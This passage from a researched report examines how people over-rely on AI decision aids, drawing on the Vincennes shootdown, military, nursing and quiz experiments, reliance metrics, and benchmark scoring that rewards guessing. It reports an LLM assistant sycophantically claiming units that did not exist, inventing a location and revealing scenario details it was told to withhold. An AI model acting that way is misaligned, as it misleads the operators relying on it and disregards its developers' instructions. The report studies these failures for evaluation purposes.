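The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the plane's true altitude on his console. Crist found that he had made no attempt to confirm the reports, although their tone must have seemed increasingly hysterical. The officer later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people and knew them to be reliable, which is usually a good reason to believe someone. Believing them was also the quickest way to reach a view with seconds left.

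But it gave a false impression of agreement. Four crew members believed that the plane was descending, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that belief independently. If one had told the other three, their agreement added little evidence.

Checking was harder because the large screens Rogers was watching could show a track's course and speed but not its altitude in real time. He did not normally use the small readout that did, and relied on operators who he thought read it better. Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and giving commanders some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist also wanted the Navy to use battle simulations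 to measure how overload and stress affected console operators.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the plane was still approaching, had not answered any warnings and was low enough to attack whether it was climbing or not. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe's argument has some force, because local rules labelled every aircraft leaving Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". But the public explanation relied heavily on the descent. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* records that Crowe at first described the plane as diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

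The crew of the Sides, 18 miles away on a less advanced ship, assessed the plane more accurately. Their captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat based on its path, the lack of fighter radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the pattern of earlier flights. In the words of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, track 4131 "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Carlson did not share his judgment because he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information than he did.

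The comparison shows that the data were good enough for a correct decision, though it isn't a fair test of the two crews, since the plane was not flying towards the Sides and nobody was shooting at that ship. It also shows a form of over-reliance that is easy to miss, in which someone with the right answer keeps quiet out of respect for a more sophisticated system.

### A language model that suggests the next move

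Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) put operators under much milder strain in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. They built a language-model assistant that proposed courses of action, meaning the steps a unit might take next. Most of the team worked for CAE, a company that makes military simulations, and one member worked for Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

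The participants had to protect a secure site in a computer simulation. They commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. When a threat appeared on the map, they sent a unit to investigate, read a short report, then sent whatever was needed to resolve the problem. Some threats were armed intruders and others were false alarms, such as a lost civilian.

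Three OpenAI models shared the assistant's work:

- o1 wrote an overall plan before the run began, which took about two minutes.
- o1-mini read the simulation's event log and suggested a next step within about ten seconds of a change.
- GPT-4o answered questions that the participant typed.

Ten CAE employees took part, none with military experience. Each did four ten-minute runs, with and without the assistant, at low and high demand. Low demand meant five threats, one after another, and high demand meant 14, which could overlap.

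| Measure (average) | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds before investigating | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

Under high demand, participants left about two more of the 14 threats uninvestigated with the assistant than without it. The difference was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, although Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable with and without the assistant. It would matter a good deal to a guard force, which wouldn't know whether an uninvestigated threat was a lost civilian or an armed intruder.

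The number of threats resolved hardly changed. Under high demand, people with the assistant resolved about 62% of the threats they investigated, compared with about 50% without it. The assistant may have helped them finish what they had started, or five units may have been able to deal with only about six threats in ten minutes, however many the participant investigated. The published averages don't separate these explanations.

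### Credible suggestions and divided attention

The assistant's advice mostly looked sensible. For an armed intruder, it proposed sending the armed unit and using the drone to watch for further threats. But the researchers judged this by reading the logs themselves and did not score the suggestions for accuracy. They also could not tell whether participants had ignored the suggestions or followed them without benefit.

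Eye tracking suggests that the assistant drew participants' attention away from the map. They looked at its window for 109 seconds of a ten-minute run at low demand and 92 seconds at high demand. When it was available, they spent 26% less time looking at the map at low demand and 19% less at high demand. The assistant wrote in full sentences, so participants had to read a paragraph to check whether it contained anything useful, while new threats were appearing elsewhere.

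A clearer display might have helped, but the assistant also needed the positions of the units and threats, which it did not receive. When several threats appeared at once, it had to rank them by their descriptions, while a participant could see at a glance that the guard was next to the gate. Advice that doesn't account for position is least useful when the participant has to choose between threats, as the high-demand runs required.

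Participants' trust in the assistant fell from 70.0 out of 100 at low demand to 52.5 at high demand, and their rating of its reliability fell from 79.5 to 62.0. The advice may have been worse at high demand, or the same advice may have seemed worse to busier people. Scoring the accuracy of the suggestions in each condition would have shown whether the advice got worse.

Some of the assistant's typed answers were wrong. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, it replied, "Yes, we do have additional Armed Units available." There was only one armed unit, and the developers had given the model this information. The assistant also invented a location for the main entrance, though at other times it replied that it did not have that information. Price and colleagues link the first mistake to sycophancy and the second to sensitivity to phrasing. Both explanations are plausible,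 but nobody tested the assistant with controlled variations of the same question.

When participants asked what would happen next in the scenario, the assistant sometimes told them, because the model that wrote the overall plan had read the scenario files. The developers had instructed that model not to answer such questions. The lack of any improvement is more striking given this extra help.

Results from ten people should not be generalised far. The participants were new to the task and had to learn to use the assistant as well. The task was also simple enough that they may not have needed advice. An experienced commander with a harder problem might gain more, and newer models could be faster and more accurate. But even a faster model would take up attention if its user had to read sentences during an emergency. Price and colleagues suggest that such assistants might be better confined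 to less time-pressured work, such as slower-than-real-time training. CSET has similarly advised commanders to set when, where and in what context their staff may use a decision-support system.

### A five-second deadline

The site-protection trial raised the workload by adding threats, which also made the problem harder. A deadline can add pressure without making the problem harder. Shajari, Liu and colleagues used a deadline in an October 2025 experiment with 30 computing students at McMaster University in Canada, reported in *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (2026).

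The students first played the arcade game Pac-Man on their own. Then an AI agent took over the controls and, about every 50 steps, asked the student which way to go. In one five-minute round, the student could take as long as they liked to answer. In the other, the agent ignored any answer that took more than five seconds. Half the students played the unlimited round first. The highest scorer would win a book.

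None of the 15 students who started without a deadline agreed afterwards that their self-confidence had decreased, compared with eight of the 15 who started with one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Similar numbers trusted the agent in both groups, at 10 and 11 out of 15.

All 30 students had faced the deadline by the time they answered the questionnaire, and the group whose confidence held up had faced it most recently. The experiment therefore shows an effect of the order of the rounds. It gives little reason to think that a deadline lowers self-confidence in people who have had time to get used to the system. Shajari and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and recommend easing people into working with an AI. They measured self-confidence with a single statement, not an established psychological scale.

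Before the second phase, 20% of students said they trusted AI agents in general, and after it, 70% said they trusted this particular one. Someone could easily be wary of AI in general but trust a program that plays Pac-Man, so the two figures are weak evidence of how trust changes with experience.

The roles were also unusual for decision support, since the AI asked the person for advice. The experiment was about attitudes and gives no direct evidence on whether people under a deadline accept more bad advice. Shajari and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on accuracy with automated decision aids. In one, by Tatasciore and Loft, high time pressure lowered accuracy and raised perceived workload. A more transparent aid improved accuracy and trust but did not remove the harm from time pressure. In the other, by Rieger and Manzey, time pressure tended to reduce accuracy, and people working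 with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Given that last result, a hospital or an army that adds a hurried reviewer to a good system shouldn't assume that the two together will do better. This doesn't mean the person should be removed, since an aid that does better on average can still make mistakes that a person would catch.

### Fast advice and slow advice

When advice arrives may matter, as well as how much time is left to use it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a drone's view of dark countryside and decided whether each object below was a target. A marker appeared over the object for two and a half seconds, and the participant had to press a button before it vanished. An AI assistant coloured the marker red for a target or blue for a non-target.

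In half the blocks, the colour appeared immediately and was right 78% of the time. In the other half, it appeared after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. Participants knew the assistant could be wrong. The last two columns of the table combine the published results with these programmed accuracy rates.

| Assistant | Person right when the AI was right | Person right when the AI was wrong | Person right overall (calculated) | AI alone |
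|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 87.1% | 50.2% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Slow | 90.3% | 61.1% | 87.4% | 90% |

People using the fast assistant did about one percentage point better than the AI would have done alone, while those using the slow one did nearly three points worse. People using the slow assistant caught many of its mistakes, but it was wrong only one time in ten, so they lost more by rejecting correct advice or failing to act on it in time than they gained by catching errors.

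The fast assistant's advice clearly misled participants more often, but they were still judging what they saw for themselves. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who always followed the AI would have been wrong every time it was wrong. These participants were right in half of those cases, so "blind compliance", the term Baker and colleagues use for their response, is too strong.

The speed and accuracy of the advice changed together, so the experiment can't strictly separate their effects. But the difference in accuracy probably worked against the researchers' conclusion. People have more reason to follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time than one that is right 78% of the time, yet they followed more of the wrong advice from the faster, less accurate one. The more likely explanation is that the delay gave people time to form their own view. Another is that some people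 had already pressed the button before the slow advice appeared, so it could not have misled them.

A short delay might therefore help in a task like this, where a person can judge the object without the system. It would help a doctor much less if they needed the system because they couldn't interpret a scan alone. Delay also has a downside, as it did in the invented hospital.

Baker and colleagues then simulated teams by combining the answers of people who had worked separately. When the AI was wrong, eight-person teams reached 74.1% accuracy with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. The researchers argue that fast advice led everyone into the same mistakes, so team members could not correct one another, much as on the Vincennes. That may be part of the reason, but eight people who were each right 61.1% of the time and made unrelated errors would reach only about 73% by majority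 vote. The simulation gave extra weight to quick answers, which presumably accounts for much of the difference.

The researchers also recorded brain activity, hoping to detect what a person had seen before the advice changed their answer. Adding those signals improved the performance of simulated eight-person teams with the fast assistant by 7.6 points. No team has yet used the method live. The preprint's exact figures need confirming because its descriptions of the set-up conflict: in one place every block has the same high workload, and in another half have a low one.

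### What operators type under strain

None of these experiments shows how strain changes the wording of a request, or whether that makes the answer worse. The students playing Pac-Man pressed arrow keys, and the drone operators pressed a joystick button. People in the site-protection trial could type whatever they liked, but Price and colleagues counted the questions without analysing their wording or scoring the replies.

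There would have been little to analyse, because participants asked only about 17 specific questions in the whole trial, an average of 1.0 per run at low demand and 0.7 at high demand. In most of their other exchanges, they simply answered yes or no to something the assistant had offered. The difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance. If it held up in a larger trial, the main effect of strain on requests might be that people stop making them, and an assistant that waits for a good question would then be least useful when its user is busiest.

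A larger trial could test this by saving every question typed under high and low demand and scoring each answer against what was true in the simulation at that moment. Researchers could then have someone calm rewrite the hurried questions without adding any facts, and send both versions to the same model. If the rewritten questions got better answers, the original wording was at fault. If both versions got poor answers, the operator had probably left something out.

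The record would need to include the state of the system as well as the text. The text of a question about track 4474 looks clear, correct and complete. Only a log of which aircraft held that number when the question was asked would reveal the mistake.

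## Nurses with right and wrong AI predictions

On the Vincennes, the air-threat adviser's console showed the correct altitude, but he and others acted on a wrong one. A nurse reading an AI prediction is often in a similar position, because the same screen shows the patient's heart rate and blood results, which may contradict the prediction. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how people cope with a wrong prediction when they have the data to judge for themselves. Their paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025. Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes the study as one of the largest experiments with human participants in this field.

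### Ten patients and four displays

The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They played nurses monitoring patients remotely. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient, up to 10. Good ratings were high for emergency patients and low for the others.

The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of it:

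- no AI help
- a percentage giving the predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations

The researchers built these tools to resemble healthcare software already in use, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

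*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the study and gives its main results. Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The algorithm had trouble with some cases that participants handled easily on their own. But when a routine case came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Participants therefore lost their advantage on these cases, though in principle they and the algorithm could have made up for each other's mistakes.

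Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the percentage, but weaker. Rayo said the prediction "swept everything else away". It appeared as a solid red bar, so some of its influence may have come from the way it looked. Showing another group the same percentages as small grey numbers would be an easy way to test this.

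Morey and colleagues argue that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that laziness does not explain the result. They cite follow-up analyses in which participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong. This is consistent with their explanation, but it could also have happened if participants looked at the chart carefully and still gave a lot of weight to a tool they assumed was usually right.

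### What the percentages measure

Performance can be 120% worse because the figure isn't a share of correct answers. According to the caption of the results chart, the percentages show the change in participants' concern relative to how well they distinguished emergency patients from other patients when working without AI. This probably means that 100% is the gap between their average concern for the two groups.

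Suppose that, without AI, participants give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others an average of 3. The gap is 4 points. These invented ratings show what different changes would mean for an emergency patient:

| Prediction shown | Average concern | Change in points | Change as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Most correct | 9.4 | +2.4 | 60% better |
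| Misleading | 3.0 | −4.0 | 100% worse |
| Most misleading | 2.2 | −4.8 | 120% worse |

A result of 100% worse means that participants are no more worried about an emergency patient than they would normally be about someone who is fine. Above 100%, they are less worried about the emergency patient than they would normally be about someone who is fine.

The percentages do not measure how many nurses would have failed to call for help, because participants gave ratings instead of choosing an action. A drop in rating from 9 to 7 might change nothing on a real ward, while a drop from 6 to 4 might mean nobody goes to the bedside.

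The published figures cover the AI's best and worst performance, so they don't estimate the effect of an average prediction. There were only ten patients, and each extreme can represent only a few of them. With 462 participants, we can be fairly certain how similar people would respond to these ten cases, but much less certain how they would respond to another ten. The results are even less certain for experienced staff because licensed nurses made up under 3% of participants, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

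### Joint Activity Testing

The nurse study used a method that the researchers call Joint Activity Testing. They have been developing it since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants. It has five main steps:

1. The researchers collect realistic cases of increasing difficulty, including some on which the AI does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it fails.
2. People who might use the tool work through the cases, with the AI and without it.
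3. The researchers score what the person decides or judges, since a score for the algorithm alone would miss its effect on the user.
4. They compare performance with and without the AI at each level of AI performance.
5. The organisation that wants the tool uses the results to accept it, reject it or pay for further work.

Most tests of decision-support software stop at an average, which can look good while the tool does serious harm in a few cases. In this invented example, a hospital tries a tool on 1,000 patients:

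| AI performance | Patients | Right decisions without AI | Right decisions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 600 (75%) | 720 (90%) |
| Mediocre | 150 | 105 (70%) | 105 (70%) |
| Poor | 50 | 45 (90%) | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 750 (75.0%) | 845 (84.5%) |

The average rose by 9.5 percentage points, but among the 50 patients for whom the AI did poorly, wrong decisions rose from 5 to 30. As in the nurse study, the staff had handled these patients well without the AI.

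Whether the hospital should buy the tool depends on how much harm those 25 extra mistakes do. The tool prevented 120 mistakes in the strong group. If a mistake in the poor group does five times as much harm, the extra ones count as 125 and the tool does slightly more harm than good, which readers couldn't work out from the last row.

An average also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If the share of patients with poor predictions rose from 5% to about 20% and the mediocre share stayed the same, the whole gain would disappear. A hospital that has the three results separately can recalculate the average for its own patients.

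The researchers concede that this method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm by itself and takes considerable expertise, and they are writing software to make it easier. The method also tests only the failures that someone thinks to include. Testers can use historical records to find where a fixed algorithm went wrong, but if a language model fails only when a doctor phrases the question in a certain way, the failure won't be in those records. AI Frontiers argues that every test will miss some weaknesses, so evaluations should also help people recognise and recover from failures nobody predicted.

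### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

The nurse study measured how far a rating moved. Many other studies count how often people accept or reject advice, which requires three facts about each case: whether the person's first decision was right, whether the AI's advice was right, and whether the final decision was right. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible combinations. Here they are with invented numbers for 200 decisions about whether a patient needs urgent care:

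| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 108 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 38 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept. The AI was wrong in 40 cases, and the final decision was wrong in 12 + 9 = 21 of them, so the rate is 21/40, or 52.5%.

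The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that people reject. The AI was right in 160 cases, and the final decision was wrong in 2 + 12 = 14 of them, so the rate is 14/160, or about 8.8%.

Automation bias is harder to express as a rate, because accepting a wrong AI prediction isn't always a sign of it. In 9 of the 21 over-reliance cases, the person was already wrong and the AI agreed with them. A stricter measure includes only the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. People gave up the right decision in 12 of those 30 cases (40%).

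In this example, people were right 70% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time. Together they were right in 165 of 200 cases, or 82.5%. A human-AI team can therefore do better than either member alone even when the person accepts more than half of the AI's bad advice.

A simpler measure, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, would be 83.5% here. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this measure. It counts 146 good agreements and 21 bad ones equally, so a developer could raise it by making the tool more persuasive.

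Sorting decisions into "accepted" and "rejected" also loses information. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, and that a wrong diagnosis may still lead them to order a useful test. They also object that experiments usually remove the decision's context, including the other tasks that affect whether a clinician would use the advice at all.

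These objections are stronger for some mistakes than for others. If a tool wrongly predicts an emergency, the nurse goes to the bedside, finds that the patient is fine, and loses a few minutes. But when it wrongly predicts that a patient is fine, there may be no later step that would reveal the mistake. An evaluation should therefore report false alarms and false reassurance separately, even if it records nothing else about the surrounding work.

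### Trivia teams with two AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates among quiz players. The researchers ran two tournaments in June 2025 with 23 experienced players, in nine teams, and 16 AI agents. Outside participants had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

In the part of the game that resembles decision support, the players agreed on an answer before seeing any AI output. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. Their first answer was right 42.8% of the time and their final answer 81.7%. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

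Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%. These percentages have different denominators from the rates in the worked table, so they don't by themselves show that experts can handle bad advice.

The 1.7% is a share of the 666 answers that the players initially got right. For 604 of them, at least one AI agreed with the player, who then had little reason to switch. For the other 62, neither AI supported the right answer, and the players abandoned it 12.9% of the time. The 12.9% is the figure to compare with the 40% in the worked table, but it comes from only eight mistakes, so the true rate could be quite different.

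The 3.9% is a share of the 998 cases in which the players were wrong and the right answer appeared somewhere in the AI output. The researchers counted under-reliance only when the players kept their original answer, so they left out teams that switched from one wrong answer to another, even though those teams also failed to use the right one. The two groups of cases can't overlap, yet they total 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions the study reports, so the exact rates need confirming.

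The players did badly when one AI gave the same wrong answer as they had and the other gave the right one. In these 31 cases, they kept their wrong answer 64.5% of the time, or 81.0% when they had been confident in it. These few cases account for about half of all the under-reliance in the study. A second opinion can therefore make things worse if it repeats the user's mistake.

The confidence scores did little to help players choose between the AIs. On one question, players correctly named nitrogen as the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI gave the same answer with 87% confidence, and the other answered carbon with 93%. When players relied mainly on the scores to choose between conflicting answers, they were right only slightly more than half the time. Each AI produced its scores differently, so the 87% and 93% were not comparable.

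Several differences between the two studies could explain why the quiz players resisted bad advice better than the nursing students did:

- **A first answer.** The players had to commit themselves before seeing the AI output. The nursing students rated each patient with the prediction already on the screen.
- **Ease of checking.** An expert who hears "nitrogen" can often confirm it at once by counting along the periodic table. Nobody can confirm a 12% risk of an emergency by looking at it.
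- **Two advisers.** When the AIs disagreed, the players knew that at least one was wrong. The nursing students saw one prediction, with nothing comparable to warn them.
- **Experience with the tool.** The players saw their AI teammates succeed and fail over several rounds, and got better at choosing between conflicting answers. A nurse may have to wait hours to learn whether a prediction was right, and may have gone home by then.

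The studies also use different measures. A nursing student whose concern fell from 8 to 5 contributed to the drop in performance, while a quiz player who became doubtful but kept the right answer counted as a success. The nurse figures also come from the most misleading predictions, whereas the quiz rates include every case. Scoring both studies the same way would probably remove some of the gap between them.

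Intensive care looks more like the nurse study on most of these points. The low quiz rates are encouraging mainly for tasks where experts can form their own view first and check an answer quickly.

### Varying wording, workload and accuracy together

Participants in the nurse study received fixed predictions without typing a request, so they could not influence the predictions by leaving out a symptom, sounding alarmed or suggesting an answer. The researchers also did not deliberately vary workload. The study therefore shows how a bad prediction affects a user's judgement, but not how the user's wording might have produced that prediction. The rewording tests usually don't measure how the model's answer affects the user's judgement, and the time-pressure experiments did not vary wording.

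*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for varying AI accuracy along with another factor, in this case task difficulty. In the study, 577 US adults each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. They were randomly assigned to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

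Bids averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. A nurse who likewise responded mainly to how often a tool failed would trust an unreliable one a little less for every patient, including those it was right about.

A study of wording, workload and accuracy would need an extra step, because wording affects accuracy. If researchers simply let busy nurses type questions and then scored their decisions, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the question, the reply or the way the nurse used it. Splitting the experiment into three stages would solve this:

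1. Licensed nurses and doctors question a language model about historical cases, some at a normal pace and some while handling alarms and interruptions. The researchers save every request and have someone calm write a neutral version of each hurried one, as in the larger trial proposed earlier for operators.
2. The researchers send every version to the model many times and have clinicians grade the replies as strong, mediocre or poor. This shows how often each kind of wording produces each kind of reply.
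3. A new group of clinicians reads the cases and records a first decision. They then see a reply from one of the three grades, chosen at random, and make a final decision. Half of them work under a heavy workload.

The researchers can then combine the stages by multiplying the chance of each grade of reply by the chance that a clinician who gets it decides correctly, and adding the three results. Suppose neutral wording produces 80% strong, 15% mediocre and 5% poor replies, and hurried wording produces 60%, 25% and 15%. Suppose also that clinicians with a normal workload decide correctly after 90% of strong replies, 70% of mediocre ones and 40% of poor ones, and that a heavy workload lowers these rates to 85%, 60% and 20%.

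| Wording | Normal workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Hurried | 77.5% | 69.0% |

With these invented figures, hurried wording alone causes a drop of 7 points and a heavy workload alone causes a drop of 6.5. Together they cause a drop of 15.5, which is 2 more than the sum, because hurried wording produces more poor replies and busy clinicians are worse at catching them. Separate studies of wording and workload would miss those 2 points, which a hospital would lose on its busiest nights, when both problems occur together.

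The calculation assumes that wording affects decisions only by changing the grade of the reply. That may be wrong, since a person who wrote a leading question may be especially ready to accept the answer it suggested. The researchers could check this in a smaller group by having the same clinician write the request, read the reply and make the decision. They would also need many more cases than the ten in the nurse study, so that one unusual patient could not determine the result for a whole grade of reply.

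## Why developers fail to anticipate these requests

A developer could collect questions from busy clinicians before releasing a tool, as in the experiment proposed above. In most of the tests described so far, researchers or language models wrote the requests instead. Developers fail to anticipate how users will word their requests partly because of habits they could easily change, such as asking experts to write the test questions. But even a careful developer would miss some wordings, because there are far more ways to word a request than anyone can try.

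### Tidy requests from experts

Before a model receives a test case, an expert has usually decided which facts matter, put them into standard terms and left out the rest. In real use, the user has to do that work. This made a difference in the Oxford trial, where neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real users would do.

Even in a trial with real doctors, researchers may give the model information that some doctors would miss. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, along with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, could only read text, so the researchers gave it a written summary that described the ECG as showing "T wave inversion/flattening".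 Some of the doctors seem to have missed this subtle change on the tracing. A doctor who missed it in a clinic would also have left it out of a request to the model.

Goh and colleagues doubt that this line explains why GPT-4's advice helped the doctors, because the patient's score on a standard scale of cardiac risk would have been "moderate" with or without the finding. But the score only shows what the advice should have been, not what GPT-4 would have recommended without the line. They could easily have checked this by deleting the line and asking again.

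For two later questions about treatment, the doctors could type whatever they liked. Many pasted in the case or the question, but others wrote their own, less tidy requests. One asked for the best management of a patient with chest pain and two abnormal results, without giving an age or a medical history. Another asked, "Why is sacubitril/valsartan not the right answer?", which assumes that it isn't. The doctors wrote these requests while calm and with the whole case in front of them. The trial shows that doctors write untidy requests, but it doesn't show that these get worse advice, because nobody compared the replies by wording and some of the short questions may have followed a longer message with the missing details.

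Vague requests are also hard to grade, because they may have no single right answer. The doctor who checked rewrites for Fraile Navarro and colleagues rejected those that softened the signs of urgency, which was right because the study tested only wording. But real patients do play down their symptoms, and a developer who tests only with the accepted rewrites won't find out how the model responds when they do.

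### More wordings than anyone can try

Suppose a developer lists ten features of a request that can each take two forms, such as calm or alarmed, brief or full, and neutral or suggesting an answer. Each case then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. Testing every version of 60 cases five times would produce 307,200 replies. A doctor grading one reply a minute would need more than 5,000 hours.

Six well-chosen versions of a case are enough to include every combination of any two of the ten features. Changing one feature at a time would have missed the safety violations in Harada's experiment, which occurred only when time pressure and an efficiency goal were both present. Testing the six versions could have revealed them if the developer had listed both features and included one of the trap cases. It could still miss a failure that requires three features at once.

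A list also contains only the features that someone thought of. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises this problem in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned about military decision support. Older software that follows fixed rules always gives the same output for the same input, but the ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can have "error modes that are impossible to anticipate in testing". That may be true of some errors, but it doesn't excuse developers for missing the ones in the earlier sections, since any doctor could have told them that patients leave things out.

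Instead of using the list, a developer can test a random sample of real requests. Suppose the sample contains 300 requests and the tool handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a tool that answers 2,000 requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

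The bound is much weaker for unusual requests. If 5% of requests are hurried, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Fifteen successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%, so the tool could fail on one hurried request in six and still pass. The calculation also applies only to requests drawn at random from real use, so 300 questions that the developer wrote do not support even the 1% figure.

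### Scores that reward guessing

A model that receives an incomplete request could ask for the missing fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even an unlikely guess raises the expected score.

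They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the formula's results for the invented hospital tool, first when "ward" had a probability of 0.46 and then in a clearer case.

| Threshold (t) | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 0.46 | Expected score at 0.80 | Score for "I don't know" |
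|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −4.40 | −1.00 | 0 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

The 0.70 row matches the hospital's threshold on an ordinary shift. Under that scoring, the tool scores highest by abstaining in the first case and answering in the second, which is what the hospital wants. Under the usual scoring, it scores highest by answering "ward" in both cases.

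The usual scoring can also rank the wrong model first. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the rest, while the other guesses and gets six of them right. The model that guesses wins by 76 to 70. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, it would lose by 52 to 70.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading instructions could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented facts. In one example of the behaviour they want to explain, they asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

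The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but not that the tests taught models to guess. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model that differ only in how their answers are scored. The ten benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so any influence they have on medical advice is indirect.

The theory from Kalai and colleagues also leaves out errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as when someone asks about "phones" but means landlines. A doctor who forgets to mention a blood result creates the same kind of problem. Asking for clarification would often be the best response to such a request, but the usual scoring gives no credit for it.

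### Uses beyond the tested ones

Developers can only write tests for uses they have in mind. For CSET, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, set out why this is a particular problem for chatbots:

1. Systems built on deep learning, the type of machine learning behind language models, tend to fail in settings unlike those in their training data. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany.
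2. Commanders therefore need to know the conditions under which someone has tested a system, and how well it did.
3. This is manageable for a narrow tool, such as one that reviews documents before an army discloses them to allies. A chatbot seems able to do almost anything, so its users can't easily tell which tasks anyone has tested.
4. Without clear limits, operators are likely to push the system into untested tasks without realising it.

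A change of user can cause the same problem as a change of task. Probasco and colleagues describe a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. A senior commander might ask it for the same summary in the same words, but would lack the background to notice a missed warning sign or an invented detail. A rewording test would not reveal this problem, because neither the wording nor the answer has changed.

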